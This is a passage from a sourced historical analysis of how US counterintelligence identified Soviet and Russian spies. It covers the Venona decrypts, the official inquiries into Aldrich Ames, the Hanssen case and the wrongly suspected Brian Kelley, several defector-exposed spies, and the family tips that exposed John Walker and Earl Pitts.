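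The telegrams are also a poor basis for estimating how many spies there were or which kinds were most common. Fuchs was exposed partly because his wartime reports passed through New York in 1944, when about half of the KGB's telegrams to Moscow were readable. If his contacts had reported through an office whose clerks used few duplicate pages, the codebreakers might have found no trace of him.

### How Moscow found out

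Soviet agents reported on the codebreaking almost from the start. Bentley said that Lauchlin Currie, an aide to President Roosevelt, had warned his Soviet contacts during the war that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. Major and Oleson treat this as established, but Benson and Warner say only that he "apparently" did it. Currie denied spying. On 1 May 1944 the KGB changed how its clerks marked the starting point in the pad. The change left page numbers visible, which helped Phillips find the duplicates that November.

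William Weisband, a Russian speaker, joined the Russian section at Arlington Hall in 1945 without the usual security check because a colonel vouched for him. He watched Gardner extract the list of atomic scientists. Venona led to him indirectly. The FBI identified the cover name NICK as Amadeo Sabatini, who pointed agents to Jones Orin York, an aircraft worker in California. York told them in 1950 that his handler had once been a man named Bill, who had proved his identity with the other half of a torn photograph of Shirley Temple. York picked Weisband out of a crowd. Weisband denied spying and was never charged with it, but he spent a year in prison for contempt after missing a grand jury hearing.

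From autumn 1949, Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet agent, received translations of the telegrams as part of his job in Washington. By late September he knew that investigators had matched CHARLES to Fuchs. In October Moscow began telling American agents who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to flee. In 1951 Philby warned Donald Maclean, a British diplomat whom the telegrams had also exposed, and Maclean escaped to the Soviet Union.

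Even if Moscow warned its agents, the Americans still had the telegrams they had been storing since 1939. But new identifications became rarer in the 1950s as the material aged. Benson and Warner write that by the end of that decade, the most important American leads again came from volunteers, including Soviet and Polish defectors and sources in place.

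## Official inquiries into Aldrich Ames: money, meetings and sources

In 1985 and 1986 the CIA lost almost all of its important sources in the Soviet Union. Aldrich Ames had named them to the KGB, but the FBI did not arrest him until 21 February 1994. Four official inquiries examined why catching him had taken so long. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) and the report by the CIA Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, concentrated on the CIA. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of Investigation* (1994) and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997) focused more on the FBI.

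### The losses of 1985 and the early explanations

Ames ran the branch that checked the CIA's Soviet operations for security problems, which gave him access to the identities of its sources. He also had permission to meet Soviet embassy staff, supposedly to judge whether the CIA could recruit them. On 16 April 1985 he left a letter at the embassy offering information for $50,000. Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat who became his go-between, gave him the money on 17 May. On 13 June Ames gave Chuvakhin documents that identified more than ten leading sources of the CIA and FBI. He later said he did this partly to protect himself, because these sources were the people best placed to report him.

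The KGB quickly arrested the sources, and ten of them were executed. The losses were the first lead, but the CIA had several possible explanations that did not involve a spy on its current staff.

One possible explanation for the CIA's lost sources was Edward Howard, a former CIA officer who fled in September 1985 after a KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, had described him. Howard had betrayed secrets, but he could not account for all the losses. By mid-1988 the CIA counted 16 recruited sources lost over two years. Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more, which left six unexplained.

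The KGB might also have been reading the CIA's communications, so the CIA ran tests in late 1985, but the KGB did not react. A senior official reviewed the lost cases and found a separate weakness in each. Then a Marine guard, Clayton Lonetree, admitted to dealings with the KGB, and a colleague said that Lonetree had let KGB officers into the American embassy in Moscow. The colleague withdrew the story, but the CIA took until August 1987 to rule it out.

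Many CIA officers also thought the KGB would never endanger a valuable spy by arresting everyone he had named. Ames's handlers later told him they regretted the arrests, but their political leaders had felt they had little choice. The KGB tried to reduce the danger to Ames by planting false explanations for the arrests. In June 1988 one of its officers told the CIA that five of the sources had been lost through their own or their handlers' carelessness. Analysts spent much of the next two years assessing his story.

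### A mole hunt without a list of suspects

In October 1986 the CIA assigned four people to study the losses. The FBI, which had lost two sources, set up a separate team of six. The CIA team looked for patterns in the lost cases but did not draw up a formal list of suspects. The FBI team found that as many as 250 people in the bureau's Washington office alone had probably known about its two sources. It did not check any of them for sudden wealth or unreported contacts, and it disbanded in September 1987.

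A single CIA investigator handled all the leads about employees. In 1988 he began looking into an officer in the Soviet division who was spending far more than his salary. The inquiry took about a year, and the officer then showed that the money came from his spouse's inheritance. By 1989 the mole hunt had almost stopped.

### The tip about Ames's money

In November 1989 a CIA employee who knew Ames well reported that he seemed to be living beyond his means. Ames had been short of money before his posting to Rome in 1986, but after returning in 1989 he had bought a house in Arlington, Virginia, for $540,000. The employee knew that Ames had had access to the lost cases and that his wife's family was not rich.

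The investigator soon found that the house had no mortgage. In January 1990 the Treasury reported two cash deposits from 1985 and 1986, of roughly $13,000 and $15,000, and an exchange of Italian lire for $22,107. Ames usually kept his deposits below $10,000 so that banks would not have to report them, but these two were larger. The Senate committee puts his salary at less than $70,000, while the Justice Department's inspector general gives $40,000 to $50,000 in describing the tip.

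The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the inquiry. When he returned, his superiors gave him other leads and sent him abroad. In August 1990 a defector said that the KGB had recruited a CIA officer in the 1970s. Investigators pursued that lead for more than a year before they judged it unreliable.

In December 1990 the investigator asked the CIA's Office of Security to re-examine Ames. Its staff checked one credit union and found that Ames had borrowed $25,000 towards a Jaguar, which made him look less suspicious. They did not ask any other bank for records because they did not know the law allowed it. Colleagues told the office that his salary could not explain his spending, and one said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy. The security officer who assessed these interviews saw no counterintelligence problem.

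The CIA accepted the explanation that Ames's wife, Rosario, came from a rich Colombian family. Ames had for years encouraged his colleagues to believe this. Some of Rosario's acquaintances had said the same when the CIA investigated her before the marriage, but nobody checked the claim in Colombia. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that the family was well connected and had once donated land worth several million dollars. Ames had also passed a polygraph in April, and that autumn the CIA put the inquiry on hold.

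The investigator had some reason to conclude that Ames's money came from his wife's family, because he had recently spent a year on another big spender whose money did come from a spouse's family. But he could have tested the explanation by asking Ames about the house. Ames had prepared a notarised letter presenting the house as a gift from his mother-in-law, and was surprised that nobody asked.

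### The access list and the matching of dates

In April 1991 two CIA officers who had worked on the losses from the beginning decided to revive the investigation. An FBI agent and an FBI analyst joined them. By August this joint unit had a list of 198 CIA employees with access to the lost cases, and it chose 29 of them for priority attention. Its members admitted that the choice relied more on judgment than on science. Ames appeared on everyone's list, but some investigators suspected others more.

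A CIA member of the unit began compiling a detailed chronology of Ames's career. A search of the agency's files turned up his reports on Chuvakhin and a 1986 query from the FBI about meetings he had not reported. In 1992 the unit found records of many more such meetings in the files of the FBI's Washington office.

The inquiry into Ames's money resumed that spring, and in June investigators finally wrote to his banks and credit card companies. Ames and his wife were charging as much as $30,000 a month to their cards. In August the person keeping the chronology compared the dates of his meetings and bank deposits, and found that large cash deposits had usually followed a meeting on the next business day.

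The Senate committee describes these matches from 1985 and 1986 without listing them, but it gives dates and amounts for some later payments:

| Contact with the Russians | Cash that Ames then deposited |
|---|---|
| October 1992: he meets his handler in Caracas | $86,700 in 12 deposits, each under $10,000 |
| 30 May 1993: they leave cash for him at a hiding place | About $22,800 between 1 and 7 June |
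| July 1993: they leave more cash | About $16,500 between 20 July and 4 August |
| 1–2 November 1993: he meets his handler in Bogotá | About $43,200 between 3 and 10 November |

Matching dates are much stronger evidence than wealth, because a rich mother-in-law could explain the amount of money but not its timing. The FBI counted more than 14 meetings with Chuvakhin between May 1985 and July 1986, a period of about 300 working days. If the deposits had nothing to do with the meetings, each would have roughly a 1 in 20 chance of falling on the working day after a meeting, and all three would have roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. The true odds were less extreme if some deposits did not match, or if Ames tended to have lunch and go to the bank on particular days of the week.

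Until the dates matched, smuggling drugs or emeralds from Colombia could also have explained Ames's wealth. FBI officials told the House committee that wealth and access together would not have justified a full investigation in 1991, because the rules required specific facts pointing to espionage. FBI staff later agreed that the matching dates met that standard. In October 1992 the unit also learned that most of the large wire transfers into Ames's American accounts had come from an account he held in Zurich.

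Even then the FBI did not open a case. Some officials accepted that the money came from crime but doubted that it proved espionage. Managers at both agencies preferred to wait for the unit's final report, which was already months late.

### Surveillance, rubbish and the house search

The unit reported in March 1993 that a KGB spy had almost certainly worked inside the CIA. It attached a list of about 40 people with access, including Ames, but did not set out the evidence against him. The FBI then assembled a new team and began an intensive investigation. Agents tapped his telephone, put a tracking device in his car and searched his office, where they found 144 classified documents, most of them unrelated to his work.

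On 15 September agents found a torn note in Ames's rubbish about a meeting planned for Bogotá. Officials told the CIA Inspector General that they were not certain he was a spy until then. In October agents found a printer ribbon in the rubbish and recovered two documents from it about CIA staff and secret operations. Three days later they searched his house and found a second ribbon, which contained a note to his handler about the meeting in Caracas. His computer held files about CIA sources and his payments, and one that identified a mailbox where he left chalk marks as signals. Early one morning that month, soon after Ames had been out, agents found a fresh chalk mark on the mailbox.

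The FBI kept watching Ames, hoping to see him hand something over, but it never saw him do so. Then it learned that he was due to attend a conference in Moscow in late February 1994. The FBI did not think it could postpone his trip again without alerting him, so it arrested him and Rosario. Both pleaded guilty in April. He received a life sentence and she received 63 months.

The FBI built such a strong case partly because Ames kept so much evidence. If he had destroyed his notes, the bank records and the meetings would still have made him the main suspect, but they might not have been enough to convict him.

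### Analysis or a Russian source?

In another version of the story, a Russian intelligence officer secretly helping the Americans provided the information that identified Ames. None of the inquiries' public accounts describes such a source.

The CIA Inspector General credits the joint unit, without which Ames might never have been caught. The sequence of events supports this. The bank and meeting records existed by 1987 or 1988, so anyone who compared them could have found the match without help from Moscow. And if a reliable source had already named Ames, officials probably would not have remained uncertain until September 1993.

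However, the CIA and FBI were certainly looking for a Russian source. From 1987 they tried to recruit Soviet intelligence officers anywhere in the world who might know about the losses, and they expected to pay a high price. The Senate committee says that the programme had "relatively marginal results" up to the arrest, which does not mean it had none. The FBI's attitude also changed. In late 1992 it had the matching dates and the Swiss account but opened no case, and the following spring it opened one after receiving a report that contained no specific evidence about Ames. A secret tip in between would explain the change, but so would the decision to wait for the report, which the Justice Department's inspector general documents.

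The lack of any mention of a source in the published reports is weak evidence that none existed, because both agencies would have wanted to protect a living source. Most plausibly, analysis made Ames the leading suspect by October 1992, and a source may have confirmed the suspicion afterwards. Overturning this account would require evidence that the source's information arrived before August 1992.

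Both versions tend to leave out the colleague who reported Ames in 1989. Of the 29 people, the unit investigated only Ames's finances, apparently because only he was already known to have unexplained wealth. Without the colleague's report, the unit might have had the chronology but no bank deposits to compare with it.

### How far to trust the inquiries

The inquiries list many warning signs in Ames's career. He drank heavily, left a briefcase of secret papers on a New York subway train and filed his accounts late. Such signs were a poor way of finding a spy, though they look damning once he is known to be one. In 1988 the lone CIA investigator reviewed 90 employees of another office and identified ten suspects, but reported that there were "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out. The CIA Inspector General also concedes that heavy drinking cannot predict espionage, because very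 few of the many people who drink are spies.

Colleagues' statements after the arrest deserve particular caution. Several people from the Rome office then recalled that Ames had asked too many questions or had failed to report meetings with Russians. Statements from the 1991 background investigation are better evidence because the witnesses did not yet know he was a spy.

The unit made a chronology and ran a full computer search only for Ames, so no one can know how many of the other 28 would have looked suspicious if it had investigated them the same way.

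The four inquiries do not independently confirm one another. Both congressional committees relied heavily on the CIA Inspector General's report for the facts. The Inspector General's staff could not interview potential trial witnesses until Ames pleaded guilty, which left them about five months. The CIA reviewed the Senate report before publication, although the committee says the resulting changes did not alter its substance. The Justice Department's full report, which is nearly 400 pages long, is top secret, so the public has only a summary.

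The inquiries disagree mostly about blame. The Senate committee holds the CIA's directors responsible for neglecting the hunt for the mole, while the House committee stresses that the investigators failed to tell senior managers about important leads, including the 1989 tip. The CIA Inspector General calls the CIA's cooperation with the FBI a model. But the Justice Department's inspector general finds that the agencies' failure to investigate together before 1991 significantly delayed the detection of Ames, and that the CIA told the FBI nothing about his money until mid-1991.

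All four inquiries judged that investigators could have caught Ames sooner. The CIA Inspector General estimates that the failure to staff the financial inquiry properly delayed the investigation by at least two years. That is plausible, since investigators took 33 months after the tip to match the dates and did most of the work that produced the match in the last few months.

The Justice Department's inspector general makes a stronger argument, because it depends less on hindsight. Only about forty CIA employees had access to nearly all the lost cases. Without knowing anything about Ames, the two agencies could have listed these employees in 1987 or 1988 and checked each of them for unexplained money and unreported meetings with Soviets, which would have brought him under suspicion.

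The same financial check would have raised many false alarms over inheritances and rich spouses if it had been used to screen the whole CIA. The most visible signs of Ames's wealth also came too late. By the time he bought the house, he had been spying for four years and the KGB had long since arrested the sources he betrayed in June 1985. Between April 1985 and November 1993 he spent at least $1,397,300 while taking home $336,164 in salary, but investigators did not finish analyzing his finances until mid-1993. Congress responded in 1994 by making it easier for investigators to see the financial and travel records of people with access to secrets.

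## Defectors and paid sources: Robert Hanssen and others

After arresting Ames in 1994, the FBI kept looking for another spy, who reportedly did even more damage. He was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spent most of his career in Soviet counterintelligence. The bureau identified him in late 2000, 21 years after he first sold secrets, when it bought a file from a Russian source.

The main public account is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003). It summarises a 674-page top-secret report but omits details about sources, so the story of the purchase comes from court papers and journalists.

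### A spy whose handlers did not know his name

Hanssen spied in three separate periods:

| Period | Recipient | Known payments | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–81 | GRU, Soviet military intelligence | At least $21,000 | His wife found him reading a GRU message in their basement |
| 1985–91 | KGB | At least $500,000 and three diamonds | He broke off contact |
| 1999–2001 | SVR, the KGB's Russian successor | $50,000, plus $50,000 that he never collected | His arrest |

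Hanssen said he stopped spying in 1991 out of guilt. The Justice Department's inspector general doubted this, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and the FBI and CIA had just begun a joint mole hunt that Hanssen knew about.

From 1985 Hanssen communicated with the KGB mainly by post and through dead drops, hidden places where one side leaves a package for the other to collect. He called himself Ramon Garcia and refused to meet his handlers, who referred to him as "B". In *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants*, the FBI agent Stefan Pluta quotes a November 2000 letter in which Hanssen called this anonymity his "best protection against betrayal by someone like me". The FBI began investigating him at about the same time.

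### How the FBI came to suspect a CIA officer

In 1989 the FBI was investigating Felix Bloch, a State Department official, on suspicion of spying for the KGB. Hanssen told the KGB, which warned Bloch, and the case collapsed. Prosecutors never charged Bloch with espionage.

The leak gave the mole hunters a promising lead because few people had known about the investigation. The CIA officer Brian Kelley, whose work had exposed Bloch, says in CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* that only about seven people at the CIA knew and that investigators eliminated everyone but him. He also seemed to know more than anyone else about several other compromised cases, and he lived a tenth of a mile from Nottoway Park in Vienna, Virginia, where the FBI had seen Russian agents operating.

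The inspector general, who does not name Kelley, calls the initial choice of suspect understandable. But eliminating suspects can find a spy only if the spy is on the list. During this hunt, the FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, although it had information suggesting the mole might be one of them.

The FBI team that studied the bureau's 1985 loss of two sources, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, could not identify everyone who had had access to their cases, because the bureau tracked its documents poorly and employees shared secrets with people who did not need them. The team nevertheless reported that it had found no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

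The FBI searched Kelley's house, tapped his phones and watched him around the clock. CBS News describes how the investigators who thought him guilty interpreted the results:

| Result | Their interpretation |
|---|---|
| Kelley passed an FBI polygraph | He was a perfect spy who could beat the test |
| A man posing as a Russian officer offered him a passport and an escape; Kelley reported it the next morning | He had recognised the ruse |
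| His house contained a hand-drawn map of Nottoway Park, which he used for jogging | The marked routes showed dead drops |
| The voice on a recording of the spy was not his | He had used an intermediary |

The first two interpretations come from Kelley's lawyer, who had strong reason to make the FBI look foolish, and the last comes from someone who was in the room. If the lawyer's account is right, neither test could have cleared Kelley, because failing the polygraph or going to meet the supposed Russian would also have counted against him.

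The inspector general also blames the belief that an objective, scientific process had singled out Kelley. That belief made his sometimes ambiguous behaviour look more damning and the lack of conclusive evidence seem less important. Several senior managers had serious doubts but did not insist on re-examining the case. The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented Kelley as a mole and asked whether he could be prosecuted. The report left out crucial weaknesses in the case.

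About eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed Kelley, according to CBS News. The CIA still suspended him for 21 months, according to The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011*. The Washington Times (2011) reports that the FBI apologised five months after arresting Hanssen, and only after pressure from Congress.

David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that the leads pointed to the CIA, and that whenever his team looked at the FBI, new information led them back to the CIA. He also said the bureau could not analyse every employee's finances just because there might be a mole. That is a fair objection to screening everybody, but it does not explain why investigators scrutinised one CIA officer so closely and nobody in the FBI.

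The hunt for Kelley helped bring Hanssen back to spying. In spring 1999 he found the investigation in the FBI's computer system and learned the suspect's name within a day. He needed money, and he later said he also wanted to "save" the man by warning Moscow.

### What the Russian file contained

The mole hunters spread word in Moscow that they would pay well for information, hoping to complete their case against Kelley. *Riddle Resolved* (Stein, 2018) reports that the espionage writer David Wise identified the seller as Alexandr Shcherbakov, a former KGB officer who was struggling financially. The journalist Pete Earley puts the price at $7 million, roughly ten times what Moscow had paid Hanssen, plus resettlement in the United States.

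CBS News describes the delivery as a single file that included a recording of the spy. But according to Time's *The FBI Spy*, a piece of a rubbish bag and the recording arrived first, and a Russian source supplied the complete file shortly afterwards. It is unclear whether one person sold everything.

The file could not simply name Hanssen, because the KGB had never learned who he was. Investigators had to identify him from what he had written, said and touched. Pluta sets out the matches, including these:

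| From the KGB's dealings with "B" | What matched Hanssen |
|---|---|
| The inner plastic bag from one of his packages | Two of Hanssen's fingerprints |
| A telephone call with a KGB officer on 18 August 1986 | Two FBI analysts who had worked with Hanssen for years recognised his voice |
| A first letter postmarked in Maryland on 1 October 1985 | Hanssen had just moved to New York but was in Washington that day |
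| A crude remark about the Japanese, attributed to General Patton | A colleague remembered Hanssen quoting it |
| News in May 1990 of a promotion that involved travel | Hanssen moved to the FBI's inspection staff, which visits field offices |
| 17 exchanges at Nottoway Park | Hanssen lived less than five minutes' walk away when "B" chose the site |

The fingerprints and the voice are much stronger evidence than the park, which had also pointed to Kelley. The letters ruled out many other people, because another suspect would have had to share Hanssen's postings, travel dates and favourite quotation.

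The FBI then collected evidence that he was still spying. It offered him a senior job at headquarters so that it could watch him more easily. Agents saw him repeatedly visit a park sign that the Russians used for signals, and they found letters to and from Moscow on a memory card in his briefcase. They arrested him on 18 February 2001, after he left a package at a dead drop. He pleaded guilty that July and later received a life sentence. Because of his plea, no defence lawyer challenged the affidavit at a trial, but the letters in his briefcase leave little doubt that he was spying.

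### Warnings that led nowhere

The FBI had many earlier chances to notice Hanssen:

| When | Warning | Why nothing came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–91 | He put large amounts of KGB cash into a savings account in his own name, a block from FBI headquarters | The FBI did not require him to disclose his finances |
| August 1990 | His brother-in-law, the FBI agent Mark Wauck, reported that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in a drawer | A supervisor dismissed the report, and no rule required him to pass it on |
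| 1992–94 | He broke into the computers of colleagues and superiors | He reported it himself, as a demonstration of poor security |
| July 1993 | He told a GRU officer that he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB, and the Russians protested to Washington | The FBI investigated but did not identify him; he followed the inquiry on its computers |
| 1996 | His only background reinvestigation raised questions about money and a Russian defector | Nobody pursued them |
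| After 1996 | Earl Pitts, an FBI agent caught spying for Moscow, suggested looking at Hanssen | Investigators remained focused on the CIA |
| 1995–2000 | He tried to install password-breaking software on an FBI computer | He said he needed it to connect a printer, and nobody put the incident in his file |
| 1997–2001 | He searched FBI case files for his own name, his address and his dead-drop sites | The FBI reviewed computer logs only after an allegation |

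The 2003 review describes most of these warnings. CBS News reported the one from Pitts, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) explains which questions the reinvestigation left open.

Wauck and the supervisor remember their conversation very differently, but the inspector general concludes that Wauck said enough to justify some follow-up. The FBI had no central office for collecting such reports, so the people who knew about the cash, the hacking and the careless handling of secrets never shared what they knew with each other.

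Szady asked whether hacking into a computer or spending $75,000 on a home improvement would have made Hanssen a spy. Neither fact would have been enough on its own, but the FBI already believed that a mole existed and could have checked both facts against the cases Hanssen had been in a position to betray. A colleague's tip about money had helped investigators catch Ames in this way.

The computer searches were the hardest warning to explain away. A nervous employee might look up his own name, but he would be unlikely to look up a park sign where Russian officers exchanged signals. A timely check of the logs could well have caught Hanssen before the FBI bought the file, but it would have come too late to prevent the worst damage. The system came into use only in October 1995, and the searches listed in the affidavit begin in July 1997. By then, Moscow had executed two of the three FBI sources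 he betrayed in October 1985 and had imprisoned the third until 1992.

Hanssen's cash was visible earlier. He told the inspector general that meaningful financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other measure. That is plausible, but he had also invented stories about family wealth and successful investments. Someone would have had to check those stories, and the CIA had failed to check Ames's.

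### Pelton, Howard, Chin and Lipka

Vitaly Yurchenko, the KGB officer who defected in August 1985, gave the Americans important details about 55 to 60 KGB assets in the United States, according to Washingtonian's *The Amazing Story of the Russian Defector Who Changed His Mind* (2018). The FBI already knew about some of them. Two of his leads concerned former NSA employee Ronald Pelton and former CIA employee Edward Howard. Information from Chinese intelligence officer Yu Qiangsheng exposed Larry Wu-tai Chin, a retired CIA translator who had passed secrets to China for about three decades.

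| Spy or suspect | First lead | Identification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelton | Yurchenko described a former NSA employee who had come to the Soviet embassy in 1980 | Former colleagues recognised his voice on FBI recordings of calls to the embassy | Admissions to the FBI |
| Howard | Yurchenko described a CIA source known as "Mr. Robert" | The description fitted Howard | None tested in court; he fled and was never tried |
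| Chin | Yu reported a Chinese spy in American intelligence | Details of a trip to Beijing matched Chin's travel | Admissions to the FBI |
| Robert Lipka, NSA | Probably notes that the KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin brought to Britain in 1992 | The notes and information from Lipka's former wife pointed to him | Statements to an FBI agent posing as a Russian officer |

The FBI had held recordings of Pelton since 1980 without knowing who was speaking. Yurchenko's description pointed the agency to a small group of people who might recognise the voice. Surveillance then produced no usable evidence, so in November 1985 agents played Pelton a recording, and he began to talk. A jury convicted him in 1986, and he received a life sentence. He had sold what he remembered from his work, so a search for copied documents would have been little help.

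Howard's case shows that a good lead can fail to produce a conviction. The CIA had dismissed him after a polygraph in June 1983 revealed that he had lied about drug use and petty theft, according to his FBI file, which the records website MuckRock obtained. The FBI was watching him when he escaped to the Soviet Union.

Chin also talked when FBI agents questioned him in November 1985. A jury convicted him the following February, and he killed himself before sentencing. Lipka gave the KGB documents as a young soldier in the 1960s and last had contact with it in 1974. The FBI arrested him 22 years later, and he pleaded guilty in 1997.

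All four men had left their agencies before investigators identified them, so new checks on current employees would not have covered them. The Senate intelligence committee complained that officials had paid too little attention to signs of trouble among former employees with sensitive knowledge. Its report is reprinted in *Decade of the Spy*, a chapter of an American counterintelligence reader.

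### Why a source can find a careful spy

A spy can hide his activities from his neighbours and avoid leaving papers at home, but he cannot control the records that the foreign intelligence service keeps about him. Its officers have to write down what he delivered, how much they paid him and where to leave the next package. Hanssen withheld his name from the Russians, but they still had his letters, a recording of his voice and a bag that he had touched.

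These records remain useful after a spy stops, so Lipka's long silence did not protect him. A source can also reveal a loss that the spy's own agency has not noticed. This helps explain the training text's claim that foreign sources led to about half of American arrests. The 2007 review calls recruiting officers inside hostile services the most valuable tool for identifying moles. That judgment comes from people who had studied classified files, but the review does not compare recruitment with other methods.

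The timing depends largely on who changes sides and what he knows. Yurchenko defected two months before Hanssen wrote his first letter to the KGB, so he could not have known about that offer. He also did not expose Ames, who had been spying since April and was one of the CIA officers sent to debrief him. Money can improve the odds, but only if someone with access to the right file is willing to sell it. The FBI's spending on recruitment was inconsistent for more than two decades, according to the inspector general.

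Spies inside counterintelligence can also remove the people most likely to expose them. Hanssen's first letter to the KGB named Motorin, Martynov and a third FBI source, Boris Yuzhin, all of whom Ames had already betrayed. In November 1985 the KGB ordered Martynov back to Moscow, supposedly to escort Yurchenko, who had changed his mind about defecting. Martynov was arrested on arrival and later executed.

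Yurchenko's return raised the question of whether Moscow had sent him to mislead the Americans. The FBI agent who transcribed his interviews told Washingtonian that everything he said could be verified from other sources. That supports his reliability, but a service planting a false defector would also give him some true information, preferably about agents who were no longer useful. Pelton and Howard had both lost their access. Still, exposing them and dozens of other assets would have been a large sacrifice for a deception, so his defection was probably genuine.

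Even a true report can mislead investigators if it is vague. In the early 1960s Aleksei Kulak, a Soviet intelligence officer secretly working for the FBI, said that the bureau had a mole. The hunt that followed lasted three decades and cast suspicion over the careers of hundreds of agents, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the FBI Spent Decades Hunting for a Soviet Spy on Its Staff*. Kulak may have been right, since an FBI team concluded in the late 1980s that there had been two penetrations of the bureau before 1964. But the team was working through old allegations in chronological order, and it had not reached the losses of 1985 when the FBI abandoned the project in 1989, while Hanssen was still spying.

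Investigators can also spoil a source's information by telling him what they already suspect. He may repeat it to please them, or reveal it if his own service catches him. The 2007 review therefore recommends that, as far as practicable, information flow only from the source to the interviewer. Hanssen had broken this rule in the late 1980s, when he disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was debriefing. A supervisor learned of it, but nobody recorded the breach or formally restricted Hanssen's access.

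## Reports by relatives, friends and coworkers

The family of Hanssen's wife noticed thousands of dollars in a drawer, but nothing came of his brother-in-law's report about it. A relative's report did bring down the spy ring run by the Navy radioman John Walker, although the FBI nearly lost that report as well.

### What Barbara Walker knew

Walker went into the Soviet embassy in Washington in October 1967 with a list of settings for a Navy cipher machine. (Herbig's list has him starting in January 1968, but *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (USNI News, 2014) reports that Walker and two KGB officers who ran him all gave the date as October.) Within a year his wife, Barbara, discovered that he was spying. She suspected, correctly, that he was having affairs, and she didn't believe that a second job had ended the family's money troubles. She searched his things and found a grocery bag full of classified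 documents. Walker admitted that he was spying and took her along to one of his dead drops, then to another before they divorced.

The KGB had warned Walker never to tell his family. When he recruited a Navy friend, Jerry Whitworth, in 1974, Whitworth's only concern was whether Barbara knew. According to *Spy Ring* (Blum, 1986), Walker testified that he had assured Whitworth she would not be a problem.

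*Decade of the Spy* reports that she kept the secret for about 16 years, although she often threatened to turn him in. In August 1984 she was working early shifts at a shop's loading dock on Cape Cod, while her former husband had their old house, a plane, a houseboat and a detective agency. She went to his office and demanded $10,000, threatening to tell everything if he refused. He talked her out of it by asking her to think of their children.

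Three months later Barbara telephoned the FBI. USNI News credits the Walkers' daughter, Laura, with persuading her. Walker had tried to recruit Laura in 1979, when she was in the Army. She refused, but didn't tell the FBI about it until March 1985. *Windflyer* (Andress and Batvinis, 2015) attributes Barbara's call to drink, poverty and years of marital misery. Andress, then a new FBI agent, spent part of the investigation keeping Barbara company, so she was well placed to judge. The Washington Post's *Spy Tip Followed Tarot Cards* (1985) reports that Barbara deliberated for about a year, which fits with the scene in the office.

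When Barbara Walker called the FBI about her ex-husband John, she did not know that he had also recruited their son Michael, a clerk on the aircraft carrier Nimitz. She testified at Jerry Whitworth's trial that she probably would not have called if she had known, according to ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022).

### How the FBI nearly lost her tip

An agent from the FBI's Hyannis office interviewed Barbara on 29 November 1984. She seemed to have been drinking when she opened the door, and she drank a large glass of vodka while they talked. She was evasive when he asked why she had not reported the spying earlier. He concluded that alcohol and ill feeling might explain her story, marked his report as needing no follow-up and sent it to Boston, where it was filed.

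His doubts were reasonable, since divorced people do make false accusations. But Barbara's resentment explained only why she was talking, not whether Walker was a spy. She had named two accomplices, Walker's brother Arthur and a "Jerry Wentworth", and her description of trips to dead drops near Washington matched KGB practice and would have been hard for her to invent. In a later interview she accurately said that Walker had collected $35,000 from a single drop, but the FBI thought the sum too large to be credible. The KGB paid him about $1 million in all.

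About a month after the first interview, a supervisor making a quarterly check of inactive files noticed the report and sent it to the FBI office in Norfolk, Virginia, near Walker's home. That office assigned the case to an agent on 25 February 1985.

The Norfolk agents also worried that Barbara might be a vengeful former wife, but they looked for ways to check her account. She and Laura passed polygraph tests. Navy records showed that Walker had been in charge of some of the service's most sensitive codes. Laura called her father while the FBI recorded the conversation, and he was interested in her rejoining the military or applying to the CIA. In April the FBI got a court order to tap his phones, although it had no evidence that he had spied recently.

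Agents did not dare follow Walker at first because he was a private detective, owned a business that searched rooms for listening devices, and was engaged to a police officer. They listened to his calls for weeks without learning much. On 16 May his mother rang to say that his favourite aunt had died, and he told her he could not come to the funeral that Saturday because he had something to do. He then gave different callers different stories about his weekend.

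On Sunday 19 May, agents in a light aircraft followed his van towards Washington. Other teams lost him for several hours in Maryland, but then found a package he had left beside a country road. It contained 129 secret documents from the Nimitz. The FBI arrested him in a motel at 3.30 the next morning.

It is unclear whether Barbara had endangered the operation. ClearanceJobs, drawing on FBI files, reports that she told both Walker and Arthur about her call, but Walker didn't believe her. Andress and Batvinis write that she had told Arthur, but that the FBI later learned nobody had tipped Walker off. If ClearanceJobs is right, the investigation may have survived because Walker had heard her make empty threats for years.

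Barbara's call gave the FBI its first lead and also identified the spy. USNI News finds no sign that counterintelligence had known about the ring before then. The FBI had one other chance to find it. From May 1984, Whitworth wrote anonymous letters to its San Francisco office, signed "RUS", confessing to spying and asking for immunity. The FBI replied through personal ads in the Los Angeles Times and offered to meet him in Mexico, but he stopped writing and agents could not trace him. They connected the letters to Walker only after finding the ring by other means. Whitworth was sentenced to 365 years in prison, John and Arthur Walker to life, and Michael to 25 years.

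### Mary Pitts and Adrian Lamo

Earl Pitts, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow between 1987 and 1992. In August 1995 the FBI began a false-flag sting against him. It sent the Russian who had first put him in touch with the KGB, and who was now cooperating with the bureau, to Pitts's home. Pitts's wife, Mary, a former FBI employee, became suspicious because of the visit. She looked through her husband's papers, found a letter that alarmed her and contacted the bureau within days.

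Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables to the website WikiLeaks in early 2010. Herbig classes her as a leaker. In online chats that May, she told Adrian Lamo, a former hacker she had never met, what she had done. Lamo had offered to treat the conversation as confidential, but he reported her to the authorities within days, and the Army detained her by the end of the month. A court-martial convicted her in 2013.

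| | Barbara Walker | Mary Pitts | Adrian Lamo |
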